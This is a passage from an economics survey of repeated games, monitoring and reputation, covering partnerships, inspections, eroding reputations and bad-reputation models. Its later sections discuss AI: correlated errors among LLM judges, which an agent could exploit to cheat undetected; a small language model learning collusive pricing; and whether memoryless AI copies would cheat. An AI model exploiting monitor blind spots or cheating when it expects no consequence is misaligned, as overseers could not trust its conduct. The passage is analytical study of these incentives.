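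The bound holds for every equilibrium, whether the signals are public or private, and even if a neutral mediator collects all the signals and privately tells each player what to do. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse. If the signals are public, separate for each player and not extremely rare, cooperation is possible once detectability is large enough relative to 1−δ.

### Faster rounds and thinner evidence

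A discount factor δ close to 1 may only mean that the rounds are short. Suppose two players discount next month by 1% and choose their actions daily instead of monthly. Their signals come from their output, which is partly luck. A day's output reflects a thirtieth of a month's work, but its noise is smaller only by a factor of √30, so each day's signal is much less accurate than a month's.

| Length of a round | δ | Accuracy of each signal | Detectability | Detectability divided by 1−δ |
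|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 0.99 | 60% | 0.167 | 16.7 |
| Day | 0.99967 | 51.8% | 0.0053 | 15.9 |
| Hour | 0.999986 | 50.4% | 0.00022 | 15.9 |

The hourly players discount very little from one round to the next, but they care about next month exactly as much as the monthly players do. Each signal becomes less informative in proportion to the number of rounds, so the values in the last column hardly change. They would rise if the players discounted the future less per month.

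Sugaya and Wolitzky work out that when rounds are very short, this game needs a ratio of roughly 2 or more to bring both players within 0.1 of the payoff from full cooperation, and that 339 is certainly enough. With a ratio of 16, the players may or may not be able to get that close. They could guarantee it by discounting next month by about 0.05% instead of 1%.

### Partners who share one signal

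Cooperation is harder when a single signal reflects everyone's conduct. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes a partnership that stays inefficient no matter how patient the partners are, as long as they discount the future at all.

Two partners each choose an effort a, which costs them a multiple of a². The probability that their project succeeds is the sum of their efforts, up to 1. Success is worth 1 to each partner, and neither sees the other's effort. The payoffs below assume that effort costs 2.8a².

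| Conduct | Effort of each | Chance of success | Average payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does what is best in a single round | 0.18 | 36% | 0.27 |
| Efficient | 0.36 | 71% | 0.36 |
| Best average in any equilibrium with δ below 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.30 |

At the efficient effort, a partner who works a little more gives up twice what they gain today, because the other partner gets half of the benefit. The threat of future losses has to supply the missing half of the incentive, so a failure must reduce each partner's future payoffs by an amount worth 1 today. But the project fails 29% of the time even when both work properly, so each partner loses 0.29 per round on average. That leaves each with only 0.07, less than they would get with no cooperation at all.

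Patience does not reduce this loss. A more patient partner needs a smaller cut in later payoffs to feel a penalty worth 1 today, but the penalty must still be worth 1. The partners do best by overworking. If each puts in 0.5, success is certain, so a failure proves that someone shirked and false alarms never happen. But the extra effort is wasteful, and the partners get only about a third of the possible gain from cooperation.

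If the partners did not discount future payoffs at all, they could reach full efficiency. The payoffs they can reach therefore jump when discounting falls to zero, so a theorem about infinitely patient partners is misleading about very patient ones.

This is consistent with Radner's earlier result that review strategies bring a principal and an agent close to efficiency. Radner and colleagues attribute the difference to whether monitoring is imperfect on one side or both. A principal whose own conduct is visible can pay for the agent's rewards and keep what the agent loses in punishments. In the partnership, both partners need rewards after a success and punishments after a failure, so neither can pay for the other's rewards or keep what the other loses.

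Shorter rounds make a shared signal even less useful. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares the effects of a lower interest rate, shorter rounds and faster reporting of results, which are equivalent when monitoring is perfect. When monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but shorter rounds and faster reporting make it harder if the interest rate is already low.

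An example shows how large the effect of shorter rounds can be. Two partners play the prisoner's dilemma above but see only their joint result. If one partner shirked for a month, that month's result would be one standard deviation lower. Both partners defect forever once a result falls below a cutoff, and they choose the best cutoff. They again discount next month by 1%.

| Length of a round | Average payoff of each partner |
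|---|---|
| Month | 1.95 |
| Week | 1.74 |
| Day | 1 (no cutoff deters shirking) |

If one partner shirks, a month so bad that it comes once in a thousand honest months becomes about 18 times as likely, while a bad day that is equally rare among honest days becomes only about 1.8 times as likely. The partners could punish only after even rarer days, which are stronger evidence, but they would then punish too seldom to deter shirking. Slower reporting can also help, because partners who learn the results of many rounds together can reserve punishment for when the combined evidence is strong, and one punishment can deter shirking in all of those rounds.

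Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz proved a result of this kind in 2007. *Moral Hazard and Repeated Games with Many Agents* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) describes it as showing that collusion is impossible when actions are frequent and the noise is Brownian (built up from many tiny random steps). The collapse comes from combining frequent actions with a signal that leaves the players no way to punish one of them without punishing the other. Frequent action alone does not cause it, since the players with separate signals kept nearly the same ratio at every speed.

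### Large groups

Sugaya and Wolitzky's paper on many agents extends the bound to groups of N members. It assumes some noise in each member's results, so that even an honest member sometimes looks guilty. It measures monitoring by its channel capacity C, the most that the signal can reveal, on average, about everyone's results. The average gain from cheating that any equilibrium can deter is at most

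(2u/π) × √(δ/(1−δ) × C/N),

where u is the range of a member's payoffs and π is the smallest probability of any individual result, whatever that member does. If information per person, C/N, is much smaller than 1−δ, members do little more than follow their short-term interests.

Suppose the public sees a single rating of one to five stars for the whole group. C is then at most ln 5, about 1.6, however many members there are. If payoffs span a range of 3, cheating gains 1 and π is 25%, the bound rules out full cooperation at δ = 0.99 in groups of more than about 92,000. At δ = 0.999, the limit rises to about 930,000, because a group ten times as large needs members who are about ten times as patient. The bound's constants are loose, so cooperation may fail in much smaller groups.

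This result depends on individual noise. Without it, a single yes-or-no signal of whether anyone cheated could keep a group of any size honest. But if each honest member looks guilty 1% of the time, there is only about a 0.004% chance that 1,000 honest members all look innocent, so the signal becomes useless.

Monitoring each member separately avoids the problem because the total information grows with the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of Quebec's maple syrup cartel, which has more than 7,000 producers. The cartel checks each member's sales, searches the premises of those who break the rules and seizes their syrup. A group can also inspect M of its N members at random each round and reveal their results. Cooperation is then possible if M/N is large enough relative to (1−δ) log N. As the group grows, members therefore need to be only slightly more patient if a fixed share of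 them is inspected, but far more patient if a fixed number is.

Even good information is not enough to deter cheating if the group punishes everyone together, for example with a price war. Suppose a group has 10,000 honest members, and each member's result is wrong 10% of the time. The number who appear honest typically varies by about 30 through luck, while one member's cheating lowers it by only 0.8 on average. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that for such collective punishments to deter cheating, patience would have to grow almost exponentially with the size of the group, even if everyone saw every member's result perfectly.

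### More judges, little more evidence

If one signal is too weak, a principal can ask several judges to examine the same case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which Gupta and Joshi cite, found that nine leading AI models carry about two effective votes. Kohli had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer.

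If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k−1)φ).

With a correlation of φ = 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes. A hundred judges would be equivalent to about 2.5, and adding more would never raise that above about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% expected from judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors. On two other sets of language problems, the panel did worse than its best member. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between actual and expected panel accuracy in the main test, and more sophisticated methods of weighting or combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap on any dataset.

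All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. These shared failures matter more for deterrence than the average does, because an agent that could recognise them could cheat safely in those cases. Adding similar judges would not help much.

Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges picking the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only about 1.4 independent votes. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between Google's Gemini models.

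Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent but less accurate. Six leading models were worth 1.88 independent votes, and adding five smaller open models raised this to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved on their own.

A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. They recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted answers before relying on their agreement. Little is known about how such shared errors affect a model that trains on the judges' verdicts. Gupta and Joshi list as an open problem how correlated errors interact with the number of answers in a training group.

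### Whether the watcher keeps watching

So far the principal has monitored at a fixed rate. In practice, monitoring costs money, and a principal who sees no cheating may cut back. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) studies a principal who uses records of past infractions to decide when to inspect.

In the model, risk switches between high and low without the principal seeing it. Infractions are possible only when risk is high, and the principal discovers them only by inspecting. Suppose risk is high half the time and switches about every ten days, and infractions average one per day while it is high. Each undetected infraction costs the principal 1, and full inspection costs 0.3 per day.

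A principal who ignores the records inspects every day, because the expected harm of 0.5 exceeds the cost of 0.3. One who uses the records but considers only today's harm and cost inspects only when the estimated chance of high risk is above 30%. The estimate jumps to 100% after a detection and falls during a quiet spell. At 30%, the expected harm without inspection equals the cost of inspecting. If the principal stopped inspecting completely, the estimate would rise again, because conditions might have changed unseen. The principal therefore inspects about 19% of the time, which keeps the estimate at 30%.

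This principal spends less on inspection but suffers more infractions, and the two effects cancel exactly. When the estimate is above 30%, full inspection costs 0.3 per day. When it is at 30%, inspection and undetected harm together also cost 0.3 per day. The records would save money only if the estimate fell below 30%, where not inspecting is clearly better, but it never does because the principal stops collecting enough data. Che and colleagues prove for their model in general that short-sighted use of the records does no better in the long run than ignoring them.

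A far-sighted principal does better by inspecting even when the expected harm today is slightly below the cost of an inspection. The extra inspections reveal when risk has returned and let the principal cut back more safely when it has not. If whistleblowers and complaints reveal enough infractions without an inspection, they can also make the records useful to a short-sighted principal.

The same motive restores deterrence when agents choose whether to cheat. Suppose an agent gains 1 by cheating and loses 4 if caught, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of inspection is below 25%. The principal cannot credibly promise to inspect just above that rate, because if nobody cheated, there would be no reason to inspect, and then everybody would cheat. Without records, agents take 60% of their opportunities to cheat. At that rate, the expected harm (0.5 × 0.6) equals the cost of inspection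 (0.3). A higher penalty does not reduce this share and only lets the principal inspect less.

Using the records only to limit today's harm does not improve the outcome, because agents cheat just enough to leave the principal no better off. But a principal who also wants data for later inspects more than today's harm would justify, and agents who expect this cheat less. Wanting data therefore partly substitutes for a binding promise to inspect. The benefit disappears if agents can see the same records, because they can then work out when inspection is low and adjust their cheating at every moment.

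*Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) adds reputation on both sides. A sender tells the truth or deceives, and a receiver trusts the sender or pays for a check. The sender may be a type that always tells the truth, and the receiver may be a type that always checks. Everyone sees whether the receiver checked, but only a check reveals what the sender did. A detected deception ends the relationship. A check does not undo the current deception, so the receiver's only reason to pay for one is its effect on later rounds.

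In equilibrium, the receiver checks when the sender's reputation for honesty is low enough and stops as it improves. For example, suppose the receiver starts out 50% sure that the sender is honest by nature, and an opportunistic sender deceives 20% of the time. After ten checks that find no deception, the receiver is about 90% sure. The chance that the next check will find a deception has fallen from 10% to about 2%, so checking may no longer be worthwhile.

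If the receiver then trusts the sender for a thousand rounds, the estimate stays at 90%, because unchecked rounds provide no evidence of honesty. The number of detected deceptions is also a poor measure of how common deception is, because it depends on how often the receiver checks. Lukyanov predicts that relationships will tend to end in clusters after bursts of inspection.

The receiver checks over a wider range of reputations when temptation is greater, and over a narrower range when the cost of checking is higher. A more patient sender needs fewer checks to stay honest. In the basic model, the sender can see whether the receiver checks, so one round without a check rules out the type that always checks. Lukyanov finds that silent audits, which the sender cannot see, strengthen discipline.

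## Whether reputation lasts and rewards the right conduct

Informative monitoring reveals how an agent behaves and, over time, what kind of agent it is. An agent that stays honest only to protect its reputation can therefore lose that reputation because of the same monitoring that was meant to keep it honest. The guarantee that Fudenberg and Levine proved for patient agents doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the agent's average payoff, calculated at the start.

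### How a reputation wears away

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies what happens to a reputation later. In its example, a long-lived player meets a new partner in every round, as a firm meets new customers. The firm's payoff is listed first.

| | Customer trusts | Customer is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is honest** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
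| **Firm cheats** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm gains 1 by cheating, whatever the customer does, and a customer trusts the firm only if it is at least 50% likely to be honest. So in a single round, the firm would cheat and the customer would be cautious. Customers never see the firm's conduct, only a good or bad result. Suppose honesty gives a good result 80% of the time and cheating 20%.

If customers know that the firm is an ordinary profit-seeker, it can earn an average of at most about 1.67 per round, however patient it is. If they think it might be honest by nature, a patient enough profit-seeker can secure an average of nearly 2. But Cripps and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, customers eventually learn that such a firm is a profit-seeker.

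The proof works by contradiction. Suppose customers never became sure whether the firm was honest by nature or a profit-seeker. They would detect any lasting difference between the two types from the results, so they must have come to expect a profit-seeker to behave almost exactly like an honest firm. But then they learn almost nothing about the firm's type from a bad result. The table shows this for customers who think there is a 50% chance that the firm is honest by nature.

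| How often customers expect a profit-seeker to cheat | Belief after a good result | Belief after a bad result | Average cost of cheating once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.5% | 28.6% | 19.8 points |
| 10% | 51.9% | 43.5% | 5.1 points |
| 1% | 50.2% | 49.3% | 0.6 points |

In the last row, cheating once lowers the firm's reputation by about half a percentage point and gains it 1 immediately, so it cheats. Customers who expected almost perfect honesty are therefore wrong, but in equilibrium their expectations must be correct.

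Customers almost never notice a single lapse, but repeated lapses erode their belief that the firm is honest by nature. If the firm cheats in 10% of rounds, customers who know this pattern and start out 50% sure that the firm is honest by nature will usually be less than 1% sure after 1,000 rounds.

Repetition alone can support some trust in a known profit-seeker, so a firm that loses its reputation does not have to cheat constantly and can still average 1.67. But the extra discipline that came from customers' doubt about its type is gone. Under a technical condition, Cripps and colleagues also construct equilibria in which the firm almost certainly ends up cheating in every round, with every customer cautious.

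A reputation can last if customers see the firm's conduct directly. One lapse then shows them that the firm isn't the type it imitates, so the penalty for cheating never shrinks. But this exception is narrow. If the imitated type is honest only three times in four, one lapse doesn't reveal the firm's type, and the reputation wears away as before. A reputation can also last if the firm would choose the same conduct in a single round, but then it doesn't need a reputation to behave well.

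The follow-up paper *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extends the result from customers who each appear only once to a single long-lived customer whose beliefs the firm can't observe. The result holds in that case however patient the firm and the customer are, as long as both discount the future.

In 1992, Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque studied a market in which an insider with imperfect private information makes announcements that move asset prices, and can profit by distorting what they announce. Honest insiders are sometimes wrong too, so a dishonest insider loses only part of their credibility after a false announcement. As Mailath and Samuelson summarize the result in *Reputations in Repeated Games* (2013), the insider still eventually reveals their type in equilibria where conduct depends only on current reputation.

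### Patience first or time first

A patient firm can secure nearly the full value of a reputation that it is sure to lose. These two results are compatible because they take limits in a different order. Fudenberg and Levine fix the customers' initial belief and then make the firm more patient, while Cripps and colleagues fix the firm's patience and then let time go to infinity.

The earlier bound for a firm that imitates the honest type shows how the two are compatible. It limits the expected number of rounds in which customers' forecasts are off by more than 10 percentage points, and it applies again from any later date, using the belief customers hold by then.

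| Belief that the firm is honest by nature | Rounds of poor forecasts, at most | Share of the firm's payoff that comes later, δ = 0.999 | δ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 920 | 40% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1,840 | 16% | 83% |
| 0.000001% | 3,680 | 3% | 69% |

More patience strengthens the guarantee if the belief stays fixed, but at any fixed level of patience the belief keeps falling until it is too low for the guarantee to be useful. A lucky run of good results can raise the belief and restore the reputation for a while, though Mailath and Samuelson point out that such recoveries become less and less likely.

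The firm heavily discounts distant rounds, but the customers who arrive in those rounds care about them. Mailath and Samuelson add that an observer often doesn't know how old a relationship is, so early conduct may be a poor guide to what the observer will see next.

### When ability becomes known

More data can also weaken a good incentive when the agent has no private information. Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) studies a manager whose ability nobody knows at first, including the manager. Output each year is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and the market pays the manager a wage equal to the output it expects. No contract rewards effort directly, but a good year makes the manager look more able and so raises later wages.

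Employers know how hard a manager in this position works and subtract that effort when they judge ability. But a manager who worked less than expected would look less able, so managers still have a reason to make the effort.

How much one result matters depends on how many others there are. Let k be the variance of luck divided by the variance of ability between managers. After t years, each year's result has a weight of 1/(k+t) in the market's estimate. One more unit of output in year t therefore raises the next wage by 1/(k+t), the one after by 1/(k+t+1), and so on. The manager works until the cost of a little more effort equals

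δ/(k+t) + δ²/(k+t+1) + δ³/(k+t+2) + …

Every term shrinks towards zero as t grows. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrects some errors in the mathematics, which leave the results qualitatively the same.)

For example, suppose ability and luck vary equally, so k = 1, and an effort of a costs a²/2. The efficient effort is then 1 in every year.

| Year | Effort at δ = 0.9 | Effort at δ = 0.99 |
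|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 1.96 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 1.47 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.91 |

New managers work too hard because each early result strongly affects their reputation, and established managers work too little because the market's opinion of them is already settled. Greater patience among managers delays this decline in effort but doesn't prevent it.

If ability keeps changing, old results become less relevant and new ones keep their weight. Wolitzky notes that effort then settles at a positive level, which is higher the more ability changes relative to luck. In the example at δ = 0.9, if ability drifts at random with a yearly variance equal to 1% of the variance of luck, effort settles at about 0.46. If the yearly variance is 10% of the variance of luck, effort settles at about 0.71.

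### Keeping some doubt alive

George Mailath and Larry Samuelson applied the same remedy to firms in 2001. In their model, a firm is either competent or inept. A competent firm can make a costly effort that improves its chance of a good result, while an inept firm never does. Customers pay what they expect the product to be worth. Occasionally, a new owner of unknown competence takes over without customers noticing.

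Suppose a firm gets a good result 80% of the time when it works and 20% of the time when it doesn't, and customers expect only competent firms to work. If customers are 50% sure that a firm is competent, a bad result lowers their confidence to 20%. If they are 99.9% sure, a bad result lowers it only to 99.6%, so the firm can safely stop working.

Now suppose the firm has a 5% chance of getting a new owner each round, and half of new owners are inept. Even an unbroken run of good results can't raise the firm's reputation above about 97%, and a bad result at that point lowers it to about 87%. If effort costs the firm little enough, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always exerts effort.

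Without changes of ownership, competent firms in this model never work, even at the start, assuming that their conduct depends only on reputation and that they don't randomize. If they did work, customers would eventually be nearly certain that a successful firm was competent, and the firm would then stop working. A competent firm that doesn't work is no better than an inept one, so its reputation would be worthless and firms would have no incentive to build it. Holmstrom's managers do work in their early years, because an able manager produces more than a less able one even without effort.

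Like the folk theorem, the remedy does not guarantee good conduct. There is always another equilibrium in which competent firms never make an effort, because customers who expect no effort pay the same low price whatever a firm's record.

Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson studied in 2012 how replacement can also preserve a reputation for being honest by nature. If a new owner takes over in one round in a thousand, and 1% of new owners are honest by nature, customers can never put the chance that the current owner is honest by nature below 0.001%. A sufficiently patient firm can then secure nearly the full value of a reputation at any point, however bad its record. If replacements become rarer, this minimum falls, so the firm's patience has to grow fast enough to make up for it.

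That result again concerns payoffs, and the firm's conduct can still be erratic. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Christopher Phelan in which customers see everything the firm does and the firm's type can change. A profit-seeking firm builds up trust, betrays it and then starts over. In their version, customers face a 50% chance of betrayal in every round while the firm is building trust, so a firm that has spent many rounds earning trust is as likely to betray the next customer as one that has just begun.

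When a firm invests in quality also depends on how customers learn about it. Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn model a firm whose past investment determines its present quality. If customers learn only from breakthroughs that prove high quality, the firm invests when its reputation is poor and stops when it is good. If they learn only from breakdowns that prove low quality, a firm with a good reputation invests to protect it, but after a breakdown it may stop investing permanently. An inspector who reports only failures may therefore keep trusted firms careful but give distrusted firms no reason to improve.

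### When looking honest requires bad advice

So far, a good reputation has required good conduct. But in Stephen Morris's 2001 model of the adviser, wanting to be trusted in the future makes well-meaning advisers useless. Suppose half of all advisers want the decision-maker to buy a product whatever the facts, and the other half share the decision-maker's aims. Buying is the right decision half the time. If the well-meaning advisers told the truth, advice to buy would raise the chance that the adviser is biased from 50% to 67%, while advice against buying would prove that the adviser is well-meaning.

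If the next decision matters much more than this one, every adviser would advise against buying. Biased advisers would do it to gain influence later, and well-meaning ones to be believed on the more important decision. Decision-makers understand this and ignore the advice. According to Wolitzky, in the only equilibrium both kinds of adviser choose their first recommendation with the same probabilities whatever the facts, so that recommendation carries no information.

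Wanting to look competent can have a similar effect. Wolitzky traces the idea to David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's 1990 work on financial advisers. Suppose asset A is the better purchase 90% of the time, a skilled adviser always knows which is better, and an unskilled one is right 60% of the time. If everyone reported honestly, recommending A would raise the estimated chance that an adviser is skilled from 50% to 61%, and recommending B would lower it to 19%. An adviser whose analysis favours B would then look more competent by recommending A.

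### The mechanic who cannot afford an honest repair

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which concern for reputation destroys all the value of a relationship. A mechanic serves a new motorist each day. Half the cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. The motorist's payoff is u from the right repair and −w from the wrong one, where w is larger than u. A motorist who stays away gets 0.

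A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, while a bad mechanic replaces every engine. Motorists see which repairs the mechanic has made but not what the cars needed. If they were certain the mechanic was good, there would be no conflict of interest, and honest repairs every day would be an equilibrium.

Suppose u = 1, w = 2, and there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. A good, honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. One tune-up proves that the mechanic is good. Motorists who expect a good mechanic to be honest will hire only if the chance of a bad one is at most two thirds. After seven replacements in a row, that chance is 56%. After eight, it is 72%, and nobody will hire the mechanic again.

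The relationship then unravels in four steps.

1. A good mechanic with seven replacements in a row faces a car that really needs an engine. Replacing it earns 1 today and nothing afterwards. An unnecessary tune-up costs 2 today but proves good intent, which is worth 1 on every later day.
2. A patient mechanic therefore does the tune-up, whatever the car needs.
3. Motorists foresee this. A mechanic who always does tune-ups is wrong half the time, and so is one who always replaces engines. Either way, hiring the mechanic costs them 0.5 on average, so they stay away after seven replacements.
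4. The seventh replacement now ends the mechanic's career, so a mechanic with six in a row faces the same choice. The argument repeats back to the first motorist, who stays away too.

The tune-up in step 1 is the better choice if

−w(1−δ) + uδ > u(1−δ), which simplifies to δ > (u+w)/(2u+w).

The threshold is 3/4 when u = 1 and w = 2. At δ = 0.9, the unnecessary tune-up is worth −2 + 9 = 7, compared with 1 for the honest repair. A mechanic with δ below 3/4 would make the honest repair even at this point, so patience causes the harm here.

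An honest mechanic would have had only a 1 in 256 chance of replacing the engine in every one of his first eight cars. Trying to avoid that small risk removes all the gains from trade. Less initial doubt about the mechanic's honesty doesn't help, because it only adds steps to the argument.

This version assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know is good. Without that assumption, some repairs can occur in equilibrium, but Wolitzky shows that the good mechanic's payoff still falls to zero as δ approaches 1.

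### What makes a reputation harmful

In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) identify the features that produce this result in a broad class of games.

- Customers can stay away, which hides the agent's conduct from later customers.
- Whatever the agent does to attract customers sometimes produces a signal that also suggests a bad type, like an engine replacement.
- The agent can make that signal less likely by doing something that is worse for customers, like an unnecessary tune-up.
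- Customers have no stronger punishment than staying away.
- Agents committed to good conduct are not too likely, relative to bad ones.

These conditions can also hold outside the repair shop. Ely and colleagues describe a stockbroker who might be the kind who always says times are good. An honest broker is tempted to say times are bad when they are good, to avoid looking like that kind. The problem could disappear if a convincing false report were much more expensive to put together than an honest one.

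Better information about results doesn't necessarily help. Suppose later motorists also learn whether each repaired car worked. If the mechanic sometimes honestly misdiagnoses a car, then whether it works after a new engine doesn't prove the mechanic's intent. Ely and colleagues show that the relationship still breaks down, however small the chance of a mistaken diagnosis.

The last condition concerns mechanics committed to making the right repair even if it ended their careers. In the example, if more than a third of mechanics were committed in this way, motorists would always be willing to hire, so the unravelling could not start. When both committed and bad mechanics are rare, the committed ones have to be far more common than the bad ones to prevent the unravelling, because good mechanics still need to avoid looking bad.

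A visible sacrifice can solve the problem. If a good mechanic can give motorists enough money to make even a wrong repair worthwhile, doing so once proves that the mechanic is not the bad type. A smaller gift does not help, because motorists still come only if they expect the right repair.

Ely and Välimäki show that the breakdown is also avoidable when all parties have long-run objectives, as returning customers do. Suppose one motorist owns a fleet of cars and also has a δ of 0.9. After eight replacements, the owner loses 0.08 on average today by hiring a mechanic who would be honest if good. But there is a 14% chance that the mechanic does a tune-up and so proves to be good, and a mechanic known to be good is worth 9 to the owner in future. The owner keeps hiring, so the eighth replacement no longer ends the mechanic's career.

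A long-lived customer does not always prevent this breakdown. *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting* (Deb, Mitchell and Pai, 2022) finds a similar one between two long-lived parties when the agent cares only about keeping the relationship going. One of its examples is a scientist at a drug company. A capable scientist sometimes has a good idea, sometimes a risky one and sometimes none, while an incapable scientist never has any worth trying. A success proves that the scientist is capable.

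Risky projects lose the company money on average, but they give a capable scientist another chance to succeed. Deb and colleagues prove that if the company can't tolerate these losses, and so needs the scientist to hold back at least some risky projects, it never funds any project. This holds even if the company is almost certain that the scientist is capable, and even if a little restraint would make funding profitable.

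The proof assumes that a scientist who has just proved capable can expect at least some further funding. The remedy is for both sides to agree to part once the scientist has succeeded. Success then brings no further funding, so the scientist has no reason to gamble for it. Deb and colleagues use the same logic to defend term limits for politicians, which improve policy because even a politician who has proved to be good must leave.

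### Trust that includes betrayal

Most of these models include a type of agent that is honest by nature, which an ordinary agent can imitate. Pei (2019), in *Trust and Betrayals*, studies the case where every agent is tempted to cheat, but some less than others. A patient seller meets a series of buyers, who each decide whether to trust the seller. Cheating a trusting buyer earns the seller 1, and honest service earns 1 minus the cost of effort. Only the seller knows that cost, but buyers can see the seller's whole record.

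Suppose the seller's cost is either 0.2 or 0.6, and a buyer gains as much from honest service as they lose from being cheated. Buyers then trust a seller they expect to be honest at least half the time. If buyers know the seller's cost, a low-cost seller can earn at most 0.8 per round and a high-cost seller at most 0.4. If they don't know it, the high-cost seller's maximum rises to about 0.62 under Pei's formula, while the low-cost seller's stays at 0.8.

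The high-cost seller gets the extra income by sometimes cheating while buyers still think the cost might be low. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, cheating damages the seller's reputation, but the seller can rebuild it through honest service and then cheat again. A seller who cheats too often loses the buyers' trust permanently. These cycles therefore end, although a more patient seller can sustain them longer.

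Pei also derives limits on how often each seller is honest in any equilibrium that comes close to these maximum payoffs. In the example, a patient low-cost seller must be honest in roughly half or more of the rounds with trusting buyers, and a patient high-cost seller in roughly half or fewer. No seller follows a rule of always being honest, not even one for whom honesty costs nothing. The maximum payoffs are not guaranteed, because there are other equilibria in which the seller does much worse.

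These equilibria are the best for the seller, but not for the buyers. A buyer who deals with the high-cost seller gains nothing on average, because that seller cheats about as often as it provides honest service, or more often.

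## Whether an AI model has a future it would protect

The sellers, mechanics and advisers in these models are still around to benefit from a good reputation. Reputation can keep an agent honest only if the agent lasts long enough to benefit, or cares about whoever benefits in its place. The agent must also value later benefits enough to give up a gain today, and a record of its conduct must reach its future partners and identify it correctly.

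A firm usually meets all these conditions together, but an AI system may meet one without the others. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*, Conitzer gives the example of a network of self-driving cars. The cars might share one objective but exchange no data, or exchange all their data while each acts for its own owner. A car that is sold might lose its data but keep its objective, or keep its data but serve a new owner. In either case, it is unclear whether the buyer has the same agent the seller had.

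### What the reward and the record cover

Reinforcement learning usually splits a model's experience into episodes, such as one task or one conversation, and credits each action only with reward from the same episode. This gives the model no direct reason to protect trust that leads to reward in a later episode.

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to set a firm's prices over 16 periods against a rival that always copied the model's last price. In some runs, they credited each price with the profit from that period and all later ones, discounted by 10% per period. The model learned to keep its price at the monopoly level, which maximizes the two firms' joint profit. In other runs, they credited each price only with that period's profit, and the model learned to undercut until it reached the competitive price. The model learned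 to act patiently only when its reward included later profits, and even then it learned nothing about what might follow period 16.

A model may still protect its reputation beyond one episode if it is instructed to consider the long run or has picked up longer-term goals in some other way. A reward-seeking model would have a reason to do so only if it expected more reward later.

An AI model that knows users keep a record of its behavior has a reason to behave well even if the developer erases its memory after every conversation. But the record has to spread quickly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Catherine Moon and Vincent Conitzer in which news of a betrayal travels through a social network, so a cheat can keep exploiting people who haven't heard it. As players became gradually less patient or gained less from cooperation, the largest group that could sustain cooperation suddenly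 shrank from everyone to no one.

### Many copies with one name

Developers run many copies of a model at once under the same name. If people catch one copy cheating, they may stop trusting all of them, which increases the total loss from cheating. Whether this deters a copy depends on whose losses affect its choices.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies of a model, and a copy that cheats gains 50 but has a 1% chance of being exposed. If it is exposed, every copy loses 100. A copy that cares about all of them expects cheating to lead to a total loss of 1,000, so it stays honest. A copy that cares only about itself expects to lose 1, so it cheats. It may lose nothing if it exists for only one conversation.

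Even selfish copies might stay honest if each treats its own decision as evidence of what the others will do, since copies of the same model tend to make the same choice. If all 1,000 cheat, exposure is almost certain, and each gains 50 but loses 100. An agent that reasons this way follows evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, a copy counts only the effects of its own choice, so it still cheats.

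Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss the same disagreement in a prisoner's dilemma played against a copy. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), an evidential reasoner cooperates if the chance that the copy makes the same choice is at least 75%. A causal reasoner defects even if that chance is 100%. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and Conitzer and Oesterheld say the literature gives little guidance on building agents that follow the evidential one.

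Similar reasoning applies to one agent that forgets. Conitzer imagines someone in a two-day lockdown who can't tell which day it is and cares only about today. Eating an unhealthy cookie is worth 1 at once but lowers the next day's payoff by 3. A causal reasoner eats it. An evidential reasoner abstains, because someone who eats a cookie today probably eats one on both days. Today is equally likely to be the second day, when yesterday's cookie would take away 3, so eating is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 on average. A model without memory could likewise reason that if it would cheat now, it has probably cheated before and damaged the trust it depends on.

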